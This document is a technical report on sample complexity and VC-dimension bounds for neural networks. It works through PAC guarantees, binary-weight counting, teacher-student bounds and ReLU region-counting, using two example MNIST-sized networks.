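# Sample complexity bounds for feed-forward and convolutional neural networks

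## What a sample complexity bound promises

A sample complexity bound describes how much data learning takes. An upper bound gives a number of training examples large enough that a network that does well on them will also do well on new ones. A lower bound gives a number below which no method can guarantee this. These bounds are part of statistical learning theory, which grew out of work by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis around 1970 on when observed frequencies get close to true probabilities for many events at once. In 1984, Leslie Valiant introduced the field's standard criterion, that a learner should be "probably approximately correct" (PAC).

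### Two networks

A feed-forward network is a set of simple computing units connected without loops, so signals pass from input to output once. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds its own constant (the bias) and applies an activation function, usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, describe such a network by three counts that appear in nearly every bound: W, the number of trainable parameters (weights and biases); U, the number of computing units; and L, the number of layers, meaning the length of the longest path from input to output. The last unit outputs a real number, and its sign determines the class.

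In a fully connected network, every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. A convolutional network, designed for images, connects each unit to only a small patch of the layer below (locality) and uses the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every position (weight sharing). Moving one filter across an image produces a new image, called a channel, and a layer usually has many channels.

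This report uses two example networks to compare the sizes of bounds. Both train on 60,000 greyscale images of 28×28 pixels, the same number and size as in the MNIST training set of handwritten digits, and answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the digit is below five.

Network A is fully connected, with 784 inputs, 600 hidden ReLU units and one output. Its hidden layer has 784 × 600 weights and 600 biases, and its output has 600 weights and one bias, for a total of 471,601 parameters. Network B has three convolution layers of ReLU units, each with 32 channels and 3×3 filters. The filters move one pixel at a time (stride 1) over an input bordered with zeros (zero padding), so every channel stays 28×28. The network then averages each channel over all positions and feeds the 32 averages to one output. It has 320 + 9,248 + 9,248 + 33 = 18,849 parameters.

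| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, W | 471,601 | 18,849 |
| Layers, L | 2 | 4 |
| Units, U | 601 | 75,265 |
| Parameters per training image | 7.9 | 0.31 |

The averaging in B counts as part of the output unit. B has a twenty-fifth of A's parameters and 125 times its units, so a bound in W and a bound in U can rank the two networks in opposite orders. B is also limited in what it can express, because after three rounds of 3×3 filters each unit in the last convolution layer depends only on a 7×7 patch of the image, and the output averages values computed from such patches.

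The word "binary" has two meanings in this literature. Binary classification means choosing between two possible answers, as both A and B do. A binary network has weights or units that can take only two values, such as −1 and +1. Binary weights make the theory simpler, because a fixed architecture can then compute only finitely many functions. This simplification does not apply to networks with binary units and real weights.

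### What counts as success

The standard set-up, presented in *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014), assumes that the n training examples are independent draws from an unknown probability distribution over input-label pairs. Training error is the fraction of these examples that a function mislabels. True error is the probability that it mislabels a new pair from the same distribution, and the generalisation gap is true error minus training error. The hypothesis class is the set of all functions that the architecture can compute as its parameters vary. Network A has 471,601 real parameters, and each setting of them gives a function in the class, though many settings give the same function.

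Success then depends on two small numbers. The accuracy ε is how far above the target the true error may lie, and δ is the probability of failing to get that close. No sample size brings δ to zero, because a random sample can always be unrepresentative, even to the point of containing the same image repeated n times. Sample complexity is the smallest sample size n at which some learning rule, whatever the distribution, comes within ε of the target with probability at least 1 − δ.

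The target error depends on whether the case is realisable or agnostic. In the realisable case, some function in the class makes no errors, so the target is zero. In the agnostic case, without that assumption, the target is the lowest true error that any function in the class achieves. A poor classifier can therefore satisfy an agnostic guarantee. If the best possible averaging of 7×7 patches misclassifies 20% of the images, network B meets its guarantee for ε = 0.01 with an error of 21%.

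### Why one function is easy and a trained one is hard

Suppose we fix the weights of network A before looking at any data. The network then misclassifies each training image independently with the same probability. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the observed share of errors among n images differs from that probability by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2nε²), regardless of the network's size. For n = 60,000 and δ = 0.05, this gives ε = 0.0055, or about half a percentage point.

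Hoeffding's inequality applies to a function fixed before the sample is drawn, but it gives no guarantee for a trained function, because the algorithm picks that function by its errors on the training images. If a thousand people each toss a fair coin ten times, the chance that somebody gets ten heads is about 62%, though for any person named in advance it is below one in a thousand. An extreme case is a lookup table that stores the label of every training image and outputs class 0 for everything else. Its training error is zero, but it misclassifies every new image whose correct label is class 1.

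The repair is to ask for more. Uniform convergence means that training error is close to true error for every function in the class at once, after which it no longer matters how anybody chose among them. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's argument is one line long. If all the differences are at most ε/2, and training returns the function with the lowest training error (a rule called empirical risk minimisation, or ERM), then

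true error of the trained function ≤ its training error + ε/2 ≤ training error of the best function + ε/2 ≤ true error of the best function + ε.

For a finite class, uniform convergence follows from adding up the failure probabilities of all its members, a step known as the union bound. The total is at most δ once n ≥ ln(2|H|/δ)/(2ε²), where |H| is the number of functions. Because n depends on |H| only through its logarithm, going from one function to a million with 60,000 images widens the margin of error only from half a percentage point to 1.2 points. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, interprets log |H| as the length of the message needed to single out one member of the class.

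In the realisable case, a weaker condition is enough. The learner returns a function with zero training error, so we only need every function with true error above ε to get at least one training example wrong. Such a function gets n independent examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ exp(−εn), so by the union bound n ≥ ln(|H|/δ)/ε examples are enough. Ruling out a bad function therefore takes about 1/ε examples, while estimating an error rate to within ε takes about 1/ε², which is a hundred times as many at ε = 0.01. The same difference appears throughout the theory.

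### Measuring an infinite class

When the weights are real numbers, |H| is infinite and the union bound is vacuous. The argument can be saved because most of these functions are indistinguishable on a finite sample. For example, a threshold function on the line assigns 1 to every x below some number a and 0 to the rest. There are infinitely many such functions, but on ten distinct points they produce only 11 of the 1,024 possible labellings, one for each position of a relative to the points. The growth function of a class is the largest number of labellings it can give to n points, which is n + 1 for thresholds.

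A class shatters a set of points if it can label them in every possible way, and the VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) is the size of the largest set it shatters. Thresholds can give a single point either label, but with two points they can never label the left one 0 and the right one 1, so their VC dimension is 1. A linear classifier on 784 pixels has VC dimension 785, one more than the number of inputs and equal to its number of parameters. The VC dimension does not always equal the number of parameters. Zhao gives the standard counterexample, the sign of sin(ax), which has one parameter, a, but infinite VC dimension, because a sine wave of high enough frequency can match any labelling of suitably placed points.

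A finite VC dimension d limits the growth function to polynomial growth in n once n exceeds d, by a lemma that Sauer, Shelah and Perles found independently. The growth function can double with each added point up to d points, but beyond that it is at most (en/d)^d. To prove uniform convergence, the proof first replaces the unknown true error with the error on a second, imaginary sample of the same size. Only the 2n points in the two samples then matter, and functions that agree on all of them count as one. The proof then swaps points between the samples at random, applies Hoeffding's inequality to each labelling, and takes a union bound over the labellings, whose number is at most the growth function at 2n. The logarithm of this growth function is about d·log(n/d), so d takes over the role that log |H| had for finite classes.

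Shattering also gives a lower bound on sample complexity. If a class shatters 2n points, the labels of n of them carry no information about the labels of the other n, since some function in the class fits every possible labelling. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show that, for every learning rule, there is then a realisable problem on which learning from n examples gives a true error of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. For the 60,000 images, this result applies if the class shatters 120,000 points.

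Rademacher complexity depends on the inputs that actually occur, whereas VC dimension depends on the worst possible placement of points. To compute it, we give each training input a random sign, +1 or −1, find the function in the class whose ±1 outputs agree best with those signs, and average the agreement over many draws. A single fixed function scores 0 on average, and a class that can produce every labelling scores 1. Thresholds on two points can match three of the four sign patterns perfectly and do no better than 0 on the fourth, so they score 3/4. As the number of points n grows, their score falls like 1.6/√n, to about 0.0065 at 60,000 points. Zhao's version applies the random signs to a function's mistakes and bounds the gap, for all functions at once, by twice the complexity plus √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

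Both measures treat a barely correct classification the same as a clearly correct one. The margin of an example is the network's real-valued output multiplied by the correct label, written as ±1. For example, suppose the function 5 − x classifies by sign. A positive example at x = 2 has margin 3, a positive example at x = 4.9 has margin 0.1, and a negative example at x = 4 is misclassified, with margin −1. A class that shatters many points may shatter far fewer if every labelling must hold with a margin of at least γ. The largest number of points it can shatter with that margin is its fat-shattering dimension. Multiplying a network's output weights and bias by ten multiplies every margin by ten without changing any classification, so margin-based bounds always measure the margin relative to the size of the weights.

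### The general theorem and its rates

A rate applies only if d is finite. It is finite for networks A and B, and for a very wide range of other networks. In *Every Feedforward Neural Network Definable in an o-Minimal Structure Has Finite Sample Complexity*, Kratsios, Cousins and colleagues (2026) proved that every fixed feed-forward architecture built from well-behaved operations has finite agnostic sample complexity, even with no limit on the size of the weights. "Well-behaved" refers to a condition from mathematical logic that rules out endless oscillation like that of sin(ax). ReLU units, convolution, pooling and attention all satisfy it. "Fixed" means that the wiring, widths, depth and placement of the parameters stay the same while the parameters' values vary. Because finiteness is too coarse to distinguish standard architectures, as Kratsios and colleagues conclude, any comparison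 between them has to use the size of d.

For a class of VC dimension d, the general theorem gives these orders of magnitude:

- agnostic case: n of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε²
- realisable case: n of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε

Both bounds have matching lower bounds, so no learning rule can improve on them by more than a constant factor on every class of dimension d. Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, quotes a lower bound of (d − 1)/(32ε) examples for the realisable case, valid when ε is at most 1/8 and δ is at most 1/100. A linear classifier on 784 pixels therefore needs at least 2,450 examples to guarantee an error of at most 1%.

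If the hidden constant is set to 1, which is generous, the theorem guarantees ε = 0.05 with δ = 0.05 from 60,000 images only when the VC dimension d is at most 147 in the agnostic case, or about 3,000 in the realisable case. For ReLU networks with W parameters in L layers, the largest VC dimension is roughly of order WL·log W. W alone exceeds both limits, at 18,849 for the smaller of the two networks.

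The two rates also differ in which learning rules attain them. ERM reaches the agnostic rate, but in the realisable case it has an extra logarithmic factor, with d·log(1/ε) in place of d. A "proper" rule is one that returns a member of the class, as ordinary training does when it returns one network of the given architecture. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, recount that for some classes no proper rule can avoid the extra factor. Letting several networks vote can remove it. Building on an idea of Hans Simon, Hanneke trained classifiers on heavily overlapping subsets of the data, chosen by a recursive scheme, and proved that their majority vote reaches (d + log(1/δ))/ε.

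Later work reduced the number of voters. Hanneke's scheme uses about n^0.79 voters, according to *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions* (2026), or about 6,100 networks for 60,000 images. Bagging, which trains each voter on a random resample of the data, needs a number of voters that grows only with log(n/δ). In *Majority-of-Three*, Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2024) split the sample into thirds, trained one classifier on each and conjectured that three votes are enough. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026) proved this in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*. The vote is wrong only where at least two of the three classifiers are wrong, and the proof bounds the probability of that happening. In practice, a factor of log(1/ε) is modest, 4.6 at ε = 0.01, and few people would train thousands of networks to remove it.

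Real problems mostly lie between the two cases, since the best function in the class makes a few errors. Write L* for its true error. Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, constructed a learner whose error exceeds L* by at most a constant times

√(L*(d + log(1/δ))/n) + (d + log(1/δ))/n,

and this too matches a lower bound. At L* = 0 only the realisable term remains. At L* = 0.01 the first term is a tenth of what the plain agnostic rate would charge. Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*, had already shown that ERM, like every other proper rule, misses the optimum here by a factor of √(ln(1/L*)), about 2.1 at one per cent.

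Even if every picture of a digit has one right label, the right labelling rule may lie outside the class, so the task may not be realisable. In that case, noise-free labels need not help much. Ben-David and colleagues cite an earlier result for classes in which two functions can disagree on infinitely many inputs, as two networks on real-valued pixels can. For these classes, the number of examples must grow like 1/ε² even with noise-free labels.

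### What to check in any bound

The formula in a theorem is seldom enough to show whether it applies to a given network. Five conditions need checking.

1. The examples must be independent, and new data must come from the same distribution. Rotated copies of a training image do not add to n, and fifty digits in one person's handwriting are worth fewer than fifty from fifty people.

2. The class must be fixed before anybody looks at the data. That covers the architecture and also any cap on the size of the weights. Somebody who tries twenty architectures on the same 60,000 images and keeps the best has searched the union of twenty classes.

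3. The loss must be bounded. Classification error lies between 0 and 1, so it qualifies. Cross-entropy, the quantity that training usually minimises, has no upper limit, and a theorem about it needs clipping or some further assumption. Kratsios and colleagues, for instance, require losses between 0 and 1 for their result on regression.

4. Many theorems assume perfect minimisation. ERM is an ideal, and gradient descent on a network comes with no general guarantee of reaching it. If training stops at a training error η above the minimum, the agnostic guarantee weakens from ε to ε + η. A uniform bound on the gap is sturdier: it holds for every function in the class, however training arrived there. The fast realisable rate needs a training error of exactly zero.

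5. The constants may be stated, hidden or enormous. For thresholds on a line in the realisable case, with ε = δ = 0.01, a direct argument shows that 530 examples are enough. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy's theorem, whose rate is optimal, has a constant of 10⁷ and asks for 5.6 billion. Mathiasen and colleagues' constant is 7·10⁸, so at n = 60,000 their bound on the error rate exceeds 11,000 for every class there is. In the agnostic case, the version of the VC bound that Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove in full allows thresholds a gap of 43 percentage points on 60,000 examples at δ = 0.05 (they note that a tighter analysis exists), where Zhao's Rademacher bound allows about 2.

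## Counting networks with binary or low-precision weights

If each of a network's W parameters can take only Q values, the network has Q^W possible settings. Each setting computes one function, so ln|H| is at most W·ln Q. This makes the finite-class bound the easiest to evaluate numerically, since it needs no shattering argument and has no unspecified constants.

### The bound for networks A and B

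The union-bound argument for the realisable case caps the probability that any function with true error above ε fits the whole sample at |H|(1 − ε)ⁿ. We set this equal to δ and solve for ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function that fits all the training labels then has

true error ≤ 1 − exp(−(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/n) ≤ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/n.

Textbooks usually give only the simpler expression on the right. For a function that makes some training errors, Hoeffding's inequality takes over. Only a training error that is too low matters here, so the one-sided version is enough, and it gives, for the whole class at once,

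true error ≤ training error + √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

Now restrict every weight and bias to ±1. Network A has ln|H| = 471,601 × ln 2, or about 326,900, and network B has about 13,065. With n = 60,000 and δ = 0.05, the two simple formulas give these figures:

| Bits per parameter | A, no training errors | B, no training errors | A, allowed gap | B, allowed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (±1) | 545% | 22% | 165 points | 33 points |
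| 2 | 1,090% | 44% | 233 points | 47 points |
| 8 | 4,359% | 174% | 467 points | 93 points |

The bound for A is vacuous, since it only limits the error rate to 545%. The bound for B guarantees that a ±1 version of B that fits all 60,000 labels misclassifies at most 22% of new images. With two bits per parameter, the bound for B is still below the 50% error rate of a coin toss, but with three it is not. The confidence level has little effect, since lowering δ from one in twenty to one in a million adds only about 11 to a numerator of 13,068.

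The exact expression gives slightly tighter bounds, 19.6% for B and 99.6% for A. The choice of inequality makes a larger difference when B makes a few training errors. At a training error of 1%, Hoeffding's inequality raises B's error bound from 22% to 34%, while Chernoff's, which uses the fact that rare errors vary less than common ones, raises it only to 23%.

Many settings compute the same function because reordering hidden units changes nothing, but accounting for this lowers the total only slightly. A has 600 hidden units, so nearly every function has at least 600! settings. Counting these as one reduces A's total by ln 600!, which is about 3,240, or 1%. The corresponding reduction for B is 2%.

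All of this assumes that a ±1 network fitting the data exists and that training finds it, and neither is guaranteed. B has to label 60,000 digits correctly from averaged 7×7 patches using only ±1 weights, and gradient descent cannot change a ±1 weight in small steps. A common workaround, BinaryConnect, keeps a real-valued copy of each weight, computes the network's output with the copy's sign, and updates the copy. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, trained small convolutional networks this way, but on at most 600 images. Rounding an ordinary trained network's weights to their signs produces a different function, whose training error has to be measured again. Extra parameters also increase the bound. For example, a learned 32-bit scale for each of B's 96 channels would add 3.5 points.

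### Does the count overstate the class?

Harel, Hoza and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets*, study binary threshold networks, in which the inputs, weights and unit outputs are all 0 or 1. Each unit computes the weighted sum of its inputs, multiplies it by a scale of −1, 0 or 1, adds an integer bias, and outputs 1 if the result is positive and 0 otherwise. The bias can take twice as many values as the unit has inputs, which covers every threshold that could matter.

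A weight therefore costs one bit, and a unit costs log₂3 bits for its scale plus roughly the logarithm of the width for its bias. The sample complexity is of order

(number of weights) + (number of units) × log(largest width),

with the usual division by ε in the realisable case. In a network of A's shape the weights account for 471,000 bits and the scales and biases for about 7,300, so the weights decide the matter.

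A count like this could still give a loose bound if binary networks were unable to produce many labellings of the same points. A class needs at least 2^d functions to shatter d points, so the VC dimension of a network with W weights of ±1 is at most W. In the 1990s, physicists studied how close it comes to W, because ±1 weights resemble the up and down spins in models of magnets. *On the VC-dimension of neural networks with binary weights* (Mertens and Engel, 1996) begins with a single unit that outputs the sign of a weighted sum of N inputs. With ±1 weights and a free threshold, its VC dimension is still N + 1, as with real weights, provided that the inputs may include zeros. The unit can shatter the set made up of the all-zero input and the N inputs that have a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Each weight is set to the label wanted for the input that has its 1 in that position, and a threshold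 of +½ or −½ then gives the all-zero input either label without changing the others.

A linear classifier on 784 pixels has a VC dimension of 785 whether its weights are real numbers or single bits, so the precision of its weights does not change its worst-case VC sample bound.

The VC dimension is much harder to determine when the inputs are ±1. For a unit without a threshold, Mertens and Engel's exhaustive search gave VC dimensions of 3, 4, 7 and 7 for 3, 5, 7 and 9 inputs. For larger N they could only bound it between slightly more than N/2 and N, though at N = 31 they found a shattered set of 24 points. Such sets are rare, and their points are nearly orthogonal. Random ±1 inputs typically stop being shattered at around N/2 points. The unit can produce at least half of all labellings for up to about 0.83N random inputs, compared with 2N for real weights. Binary weights therefore limit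 the class on typical data, but the VC dimension does not reflect this.

Mertens and Engel also built shattered sets for two-layer networks whose output is the majority vote of several such units, each with its own group of inputs. For 21 inputs in three groups of seven, the VC dimension is exactly 21, the number of first-layer weights. Counting bits therefore gives the best possible bound for that network when the labels can be arbitrary.

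### Paying for the teacher instead of the student

Labels in practice are not arbitrary. Suppose a small "teacher" network generates them all, and the "student" network we fit is much larger. A rule that always returns the smallest network fitting the data then needs a number of samples proportional only to the length of the teacher's description. The teacher fits the data, so the smallest fitting network is no larger than the teacher, and the union bound has to cover only networks up to that size.

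More surprisingly, a random network that fits the training labels does nearly as well. The procedure for finding one, called "guess and check", redraws all the parameters at random until the network fits every training label. It is impractical for training real networks but simple enough to analyse. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) analyses it as follows.

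1. Let p be the probability that one random draw computes exactly the teacher's function.
2. Imagine writing down the whole list of random networks before seeing any data. Guess and check returns the first one on the list that fits.
3. A copy of the teacher fits any training set. With high probability one turns up within a small multiple of 1/p draws, so the procedure stops by then.
4. The returned network therefore comes from a list of about 1/p networks, fixed in advance. The finite-class bound applies with 1/p in place of |H|.

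A sample of n ≥ (ln(1/p) + 3·ln(2/δ))/ε examples is enough. This bound depends on p instead of the size of the student's class.

We still have to show that p is not too small, which requires 0 to be among the permitted values. Suppose network A has weights in {−1, 0, 1} and the teacher is a network of the same kind with 10 hidden units. A random student computes the teacher's function if ten of its units match the teacher's and the other 590 have an outgoing weight of zero. The 462,560 incoming weights and 590 biases of those other units can then take any permitted values. Only 8,451 parameters have to take particular values, so p is at least 3^(−8,451). The resulting bound on the error is 15.5%, compared with 864% from the direct count for three-valued weights. Doubling the hidden layer to 1,200 units raises the bound only to 16.6%. Returning the smallest fitting network would give a bound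 of 14.4%.

This redundancy gives simple functions vastly more parameter settings than complicated ones, so a uniform draw over parameters is far from uniform over functions. Reordering units, by contrast, multiplies the number of settings for nearly every function by the same factor.

In deeper networks the saving is smaller, because each unit copied from the teacher must also be unaffected by all the surplus units in the layer below. Buzaglo and colleagues recover most of the lost saving by giving every unit a scale that can be zero, so that one parameter switches the unit off. The same argument applies to convolutional networks, with channels in place of units. If a teacher with eight channels per layer labels the digits, the bound for three-valued B is 35% by direct counting, 8.7% by this argument without scales, and 2.6% with scales.

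The weakness of this bound is that it assumes a small teacher network that makes no errors. Nobody has exhibited an eight-channel network that labels every digit correctly, and Buzaglo and colleagues remark that no network has reached zero test error even on MNIST. They therefore calculate how small a teacher would have to be for the bound to match the error that networks actually make. For ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of photographs, the teacher could have only an eighth of the channels and about 241,000 parameters. A network of that size can compute complicated functions, so the figure is not absurd, but the calculation does not show that such a teacher exists. However, the bound requires only that the teacher exist, whereas bounds based on compression need a short description of the trained network itself.

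If the best teacher makes some errors, the bound still holds, but at the slower rate of 1/ε². Buzaglo and colleagues also prove a version for two-layer networks with real-valued weights, in which a margin replaces the limited precision. For random Gaussian inputs, they found margins close to the computer's rounding error, so this version was no better than counting bits.

### When some labels are wrong

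Real training sets contain mislabelled images, and a network that fits every label has to memorise the wrong ones. Suppose a fraction ε* of the teacher's labels are flipped. Recording which ones takes about h(ε*) = −ε*·log₂ε* − (1 − ε*)·log₂(1 − ε*) bits per example, where h is the binary entropy. At 10% noise this is 0.47 bits per example, or about 28,000 bits for 60,000 images. Harel and colleagues proved that a binary threshold network can store the flips in roughly that many extra weights, which is close to the minimum possible.

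The description of the fitting network now grows in proportion to n, so more data cannot drive the bound to zero. Putting h(ε*) bits per example into the exact form of the finite-class bound gives an error of 1 − 2^(−h(ε*)). Harel and colleagues obtain the same limit by more carefully analyzing how much information the network carries about its training set. This limit holds for arbitrary noise, both for the smallest fitting network and for a fitting network drawn at random. They also show that the error settles at 2ε*(1 − ε*) if the flips are independent of the images.

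At 10% noise these limits are 28% and 18%. Both fall between 10%, the best possible error against noisy labels, and 50%, the error from guessing. This middle outcome is called "tempered" overfitting. With independent noise, the network behaves as though it also flipped the teacher's answer on 10% of new images, much as a rule that copies the label of the nearest training image would.

The theorem's conditions rule out both example networks. The theorem requires at least 16 layers, binary inputs, and no image that appears twice with opposite labels. For random draws, the layers must also be wider than about n^(3/4), which is 3,800 units at n = 60,000 before logarithmic factors. And n must be much larger than the square of the number of inputs, which for 784 pixels is about 615,000, ten times the size of the training set. Finally, n must far exceed the fourth power of the number of units in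 the teacher, which is already 65,536 for 16 units.

Extra precision also worsens the error limit for arbitrary noise. With Q possible values per weight, the limit becomes 1 − Q^(−h(ε*)), because the proof does not use the additional values to store the flips more compactly. At 10% noise and four values per weight, the limit is 48%, barely better than chance.

### Is a trained network like a random one?

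These guarantees cover networks drawn at random from those that fit, but people train networks by gradient descent. The guarantees would matter in practice if trained networks behaved like randomly drawn ones, and there is some reason to hope that they do. In the example of B with an eight-channel teacher and no scales, Buzaglo and colleagues' theorem puts the share of fitting networks with an error above 20% at less than one in 10^490. A training method would need a strong bias towards such networks to find one. The theorem doesn't rule out that bias, though, and the experiments suggest that gradient descent is strongly biased towards some networks over others.

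The volume hypothesis holds that networks generalise because most parameter settings that fit the training data also do well on new data. Chiang and colleagues supported it in 2023 with experiments on small problems, where guess and check, which draws random weights until the network fits the training data, reached test accuracy similar to that of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights on a few examples at a time. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, attributed the similarity to poorly chosen initial weights for SGD. They fitted 2,000 small convolutional networks to 16 images of zeros and sevens. With the large initial weights that Chiang and colleagues had used, SGD reached 83.6% test accuracy and guess and check 82.8%. Large weights make the loss tiny as soon as the network fits the labels, so training practically stops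 there, with small margins. With standard initial weights, SGD reached 96.3%, while the accuracy of guess and check did not change, since rescaling a layer of a ReLU network without biases does not change its classifications. Using wider networks improved the accuracy of SGD and left that of guess and check about the same.

That result comes from only 16 images, and guess and check becomes impractical beyond a few dozen. For larger training sets, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, used methods from molecular simulation to estimate how much of the parameter space corresponds to each level of test performance. Across four tasks, the most common kind of low-loss network generalised at least as well as the SGD-trained one, though the advantage shrank in wider networks.

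Pakman and colleagues looked for a way to reconcile the two findings and worked with ±1 weights throughout. Their method is a random walk that flips a few weights at a time and avoids combinations of training and test accuracy that it has already visited often, which lets it estimate how many networks have each combination. For their basic network, with 75,958 binary weights and ten classes of digits, the test accuracies were:

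| Training images | Typical fitting network | Gradient descent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 points |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 points |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 points |

They conclude that the advantage of gradient training generally diminishes as data grow. Measured in percentage points, the advantage was smaller at 600 images than at 30 for every network and dataset they tried, although it rose between 300 and 600 in four of twelve comparisons. Measured as a ratio, it sometimes grew. The typical network made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent at 30 images and 2.2 times as many at 600, but the ratio for the same network fell on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. Nobody has made a similar measurement at 60,000 images, and a single run at 600 took up to 645 hours.

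The same table supports the counting argument in another way. With 600 images, direct counting gives an upper bound of almost 8,800% on this network's error, while a typical network that fits them has an error of 25%. Because no gradient descent is involved, the architecture alone must favour functions that generalise.

How well guess and check generalises depends on the architecture. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) gave the first proof that it can do worse than gradient descent. The paper studies matrix factorisation, where a product of weight matrices has to recover a hidden matrix from a few measurements. As the layers widen, the entries of a random product become independent of one another, so fitting the measurements gives no information about the rest of the matrix, and guess and check does no better than ignoring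 the data. Gradient descent still succeeds, at least in the two-layer linear case, where there is a proof. Under stronger assumptions, adding depth instead makes guess and check generalise almost perfectly.

This is consistent with the teacher argument. Alexander and colleagues draw real-valued weights, which are never exactly zero, so surplus units never switch off. In Buzaglo and colleagues' networks, each weight is zero with probability 1/Q, but the bound still worsens steadily as the student gets wider.

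Trained networks can also perform worse than typical ones. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compared the two on modular arithmetic after each had also memorised noisy data. It reports about 95% accuracy on the original task for randomly sampled networks and about 75% for networks trained with AdamW, a widely used variant of gradient descent.

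## Bounding the VC dimension of networks with real weights

Real weights can take infinitely many values, so we have to bound the VC dimension by counting labellings instead of functions. For a network, this means counting regions in its parameter space.

For example, a single unit with one input x computes the sign of wx + b. Each setting of the unit is a point in the plane with coordinates w and b, and each input x corresponds to a line in this plane, wx + b = 0. Settings on one side of the line give x the label 1, and settings on the other side give it 0. The lines for n different inputs all pass through the origin, so they cut the plane into 2n sectors, and all the settings within a sector produce the same labels. For ten inputs, the infinitely many settings therefore produce only 20 of the 1,024 possible labellings.

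The bounds for whole networks use the same method. We fix n inputs, treat the parameters as coordinates, and bound the number of regions of parameter space in which the labels of all n inputs stay the same. Shattering the inputs requires at least 2ⁿ regions, so if the bound grows only polynomially in n, the class cannot shatter any set of n inputs once n is large enough that 2ⁿ exceeds the bound.

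### Threshold units

Suppose network A had threshold units, with outputs of 0 or 1, instead of ReLU units. Each hidden unit would then be a linear classifier with 785 parameters and VC dimension 785, so by the Sauer–Shelah–Perles lemma it could label n images in at most (en/785)^785 ways. The 600 hidden units have separate weights, so together they could produce at most (en/785)^471,000 output patterns on those images.

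For any one of these patterns, the output unit receives n fixed strings of 600 zeros and ones, regardless of which hidden weights produced them. The output unit is a linear classifier with 601 parameters, so it can label the strings in at most (en/601)^601 ways. The number of labellings for the whole network is at most the number of patterns times this bound.

Deeper networks repeat this step once per layer, and each parameter adds 1 to the exponent. Zhao presents the proof in this form and rounds the total up to (en)^W. If the class shatters n points, then 2ⁿ ≤ (en)^W, or

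n ≤ W·log₂(en).

Because n also appears inside the logarithm, it can exceed W by a factor of about log W, so the VC dimension is at most of order W log W. For network A with threshold units, solving the inequality gives a bound of 11.8 million. Keeping the denominators 785 and 601 lowers the bound to 6.9 million.

Bartlett and colleagues trace the bound, in the slightly sharper form W log U, to Thomas Cover in 1968 and to Baum and Haussler's *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?* (1989). Baum and Haussler used it to show that if a threshold network is trained on at least on the order of (W/ε)·log(U/ε) examples and misclassifies at most a fraction ε/2 of them, it will almost certainly misclassify at most a fraction ε of new ones. They also proved that, for fully connected networks with one hidden layer, any learning algorithm needs at least on the order of W/ε examples to guarantee this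 for every distribution. Without the constant, this lower bound is 4.7 million images for network A at ε = 0.1.

### ReLU units

The threshold argument fails for ReLU units because fixing which hidden units are active does not fix their outputs. An active ReLU unit outputs its weighted sum, which changes with its weights, so the next layer no longer receives fixed strings. However, the formula for the output does stay fixed, and Bartlett and colleagues use this to divide up the parameter space one layer at a time.

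1. Fix n inputs. Their pixel values are now constants, and the W parameters are the variables.
2. In the first layer, the weighted sum of each unit on each input is a linear expression in the parameters. Its sign determines whether the unit is active on that input. Divide the parameter space into regions within which none of these signs changes.
3. Within one region, every first-layer output is either zero or a fixed linear expression. A second-layer unit multiplies these outputs by its own weights, so its weighted sum is a polynomial of degree 2. The signs of these polynomials divide the region further.
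4. Continue in the same way. Within each region left by the earlier layers, every weighted sum in layer i is a polynomial of degree at most i.
5. In the last layer, the sign of the polynomial is the label itself. The number of labellings is therefore at most the number of regions left by the hidden layers times the largest number of sign patterns that the n output polynomials can take within one region.

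The proof now needs a limit on how many sign patterns a set of polynomials can produce. Hugh Warren supplied one in 1968. In the form that Bartlett and colleagues use, Warren's lemma applies to M polynomials of degree at most D in W variables, with M at least W. As the variables range over all real values, the polynomials take at most

2·(2eMD/W)^W

different sign patterns. A polynomial can change sign only where it equals zero, and its degree limits how intricately that set of zeros can wind through the space and cross other such sets. The number of polynomials appears only in the base, so adding more inputs increases the count like a power instead of doubling it each time. The lemma is not precise. A hundred lines in a plane make at most 5,051 regions, and the lemma allows about 148,000, but 2^100 has 31 digits.

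Warren's original theorem excludes parameter settings where some polynomial is exactly zero, but a ReLU network treats zero like a negative number. *Sharp Approximation Rates for Neural Networks with Affine Latent Parameterizations* (2026) handles these settings by subtracting the same small positive constant from every polynomial. This makes the zeros negative, and if the constant is small enough, every sign pattern still occurs.

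Applying the lemma to each layer and multiplying gives, for ReLU networks and large enough n,

number of labellings ≤ the product over layers i of 2·(2e·n·i·kᵢ/Wᵢ)^Wᵢ,

where kᵢ is the number of units in layer i and Wᵢ is the number of parameters in layers 1 to i together. The earlier layers' parameters have to be included because the polynomials in layer i still depend on them. In a threshold network they do not, so there each parameter counts only once.

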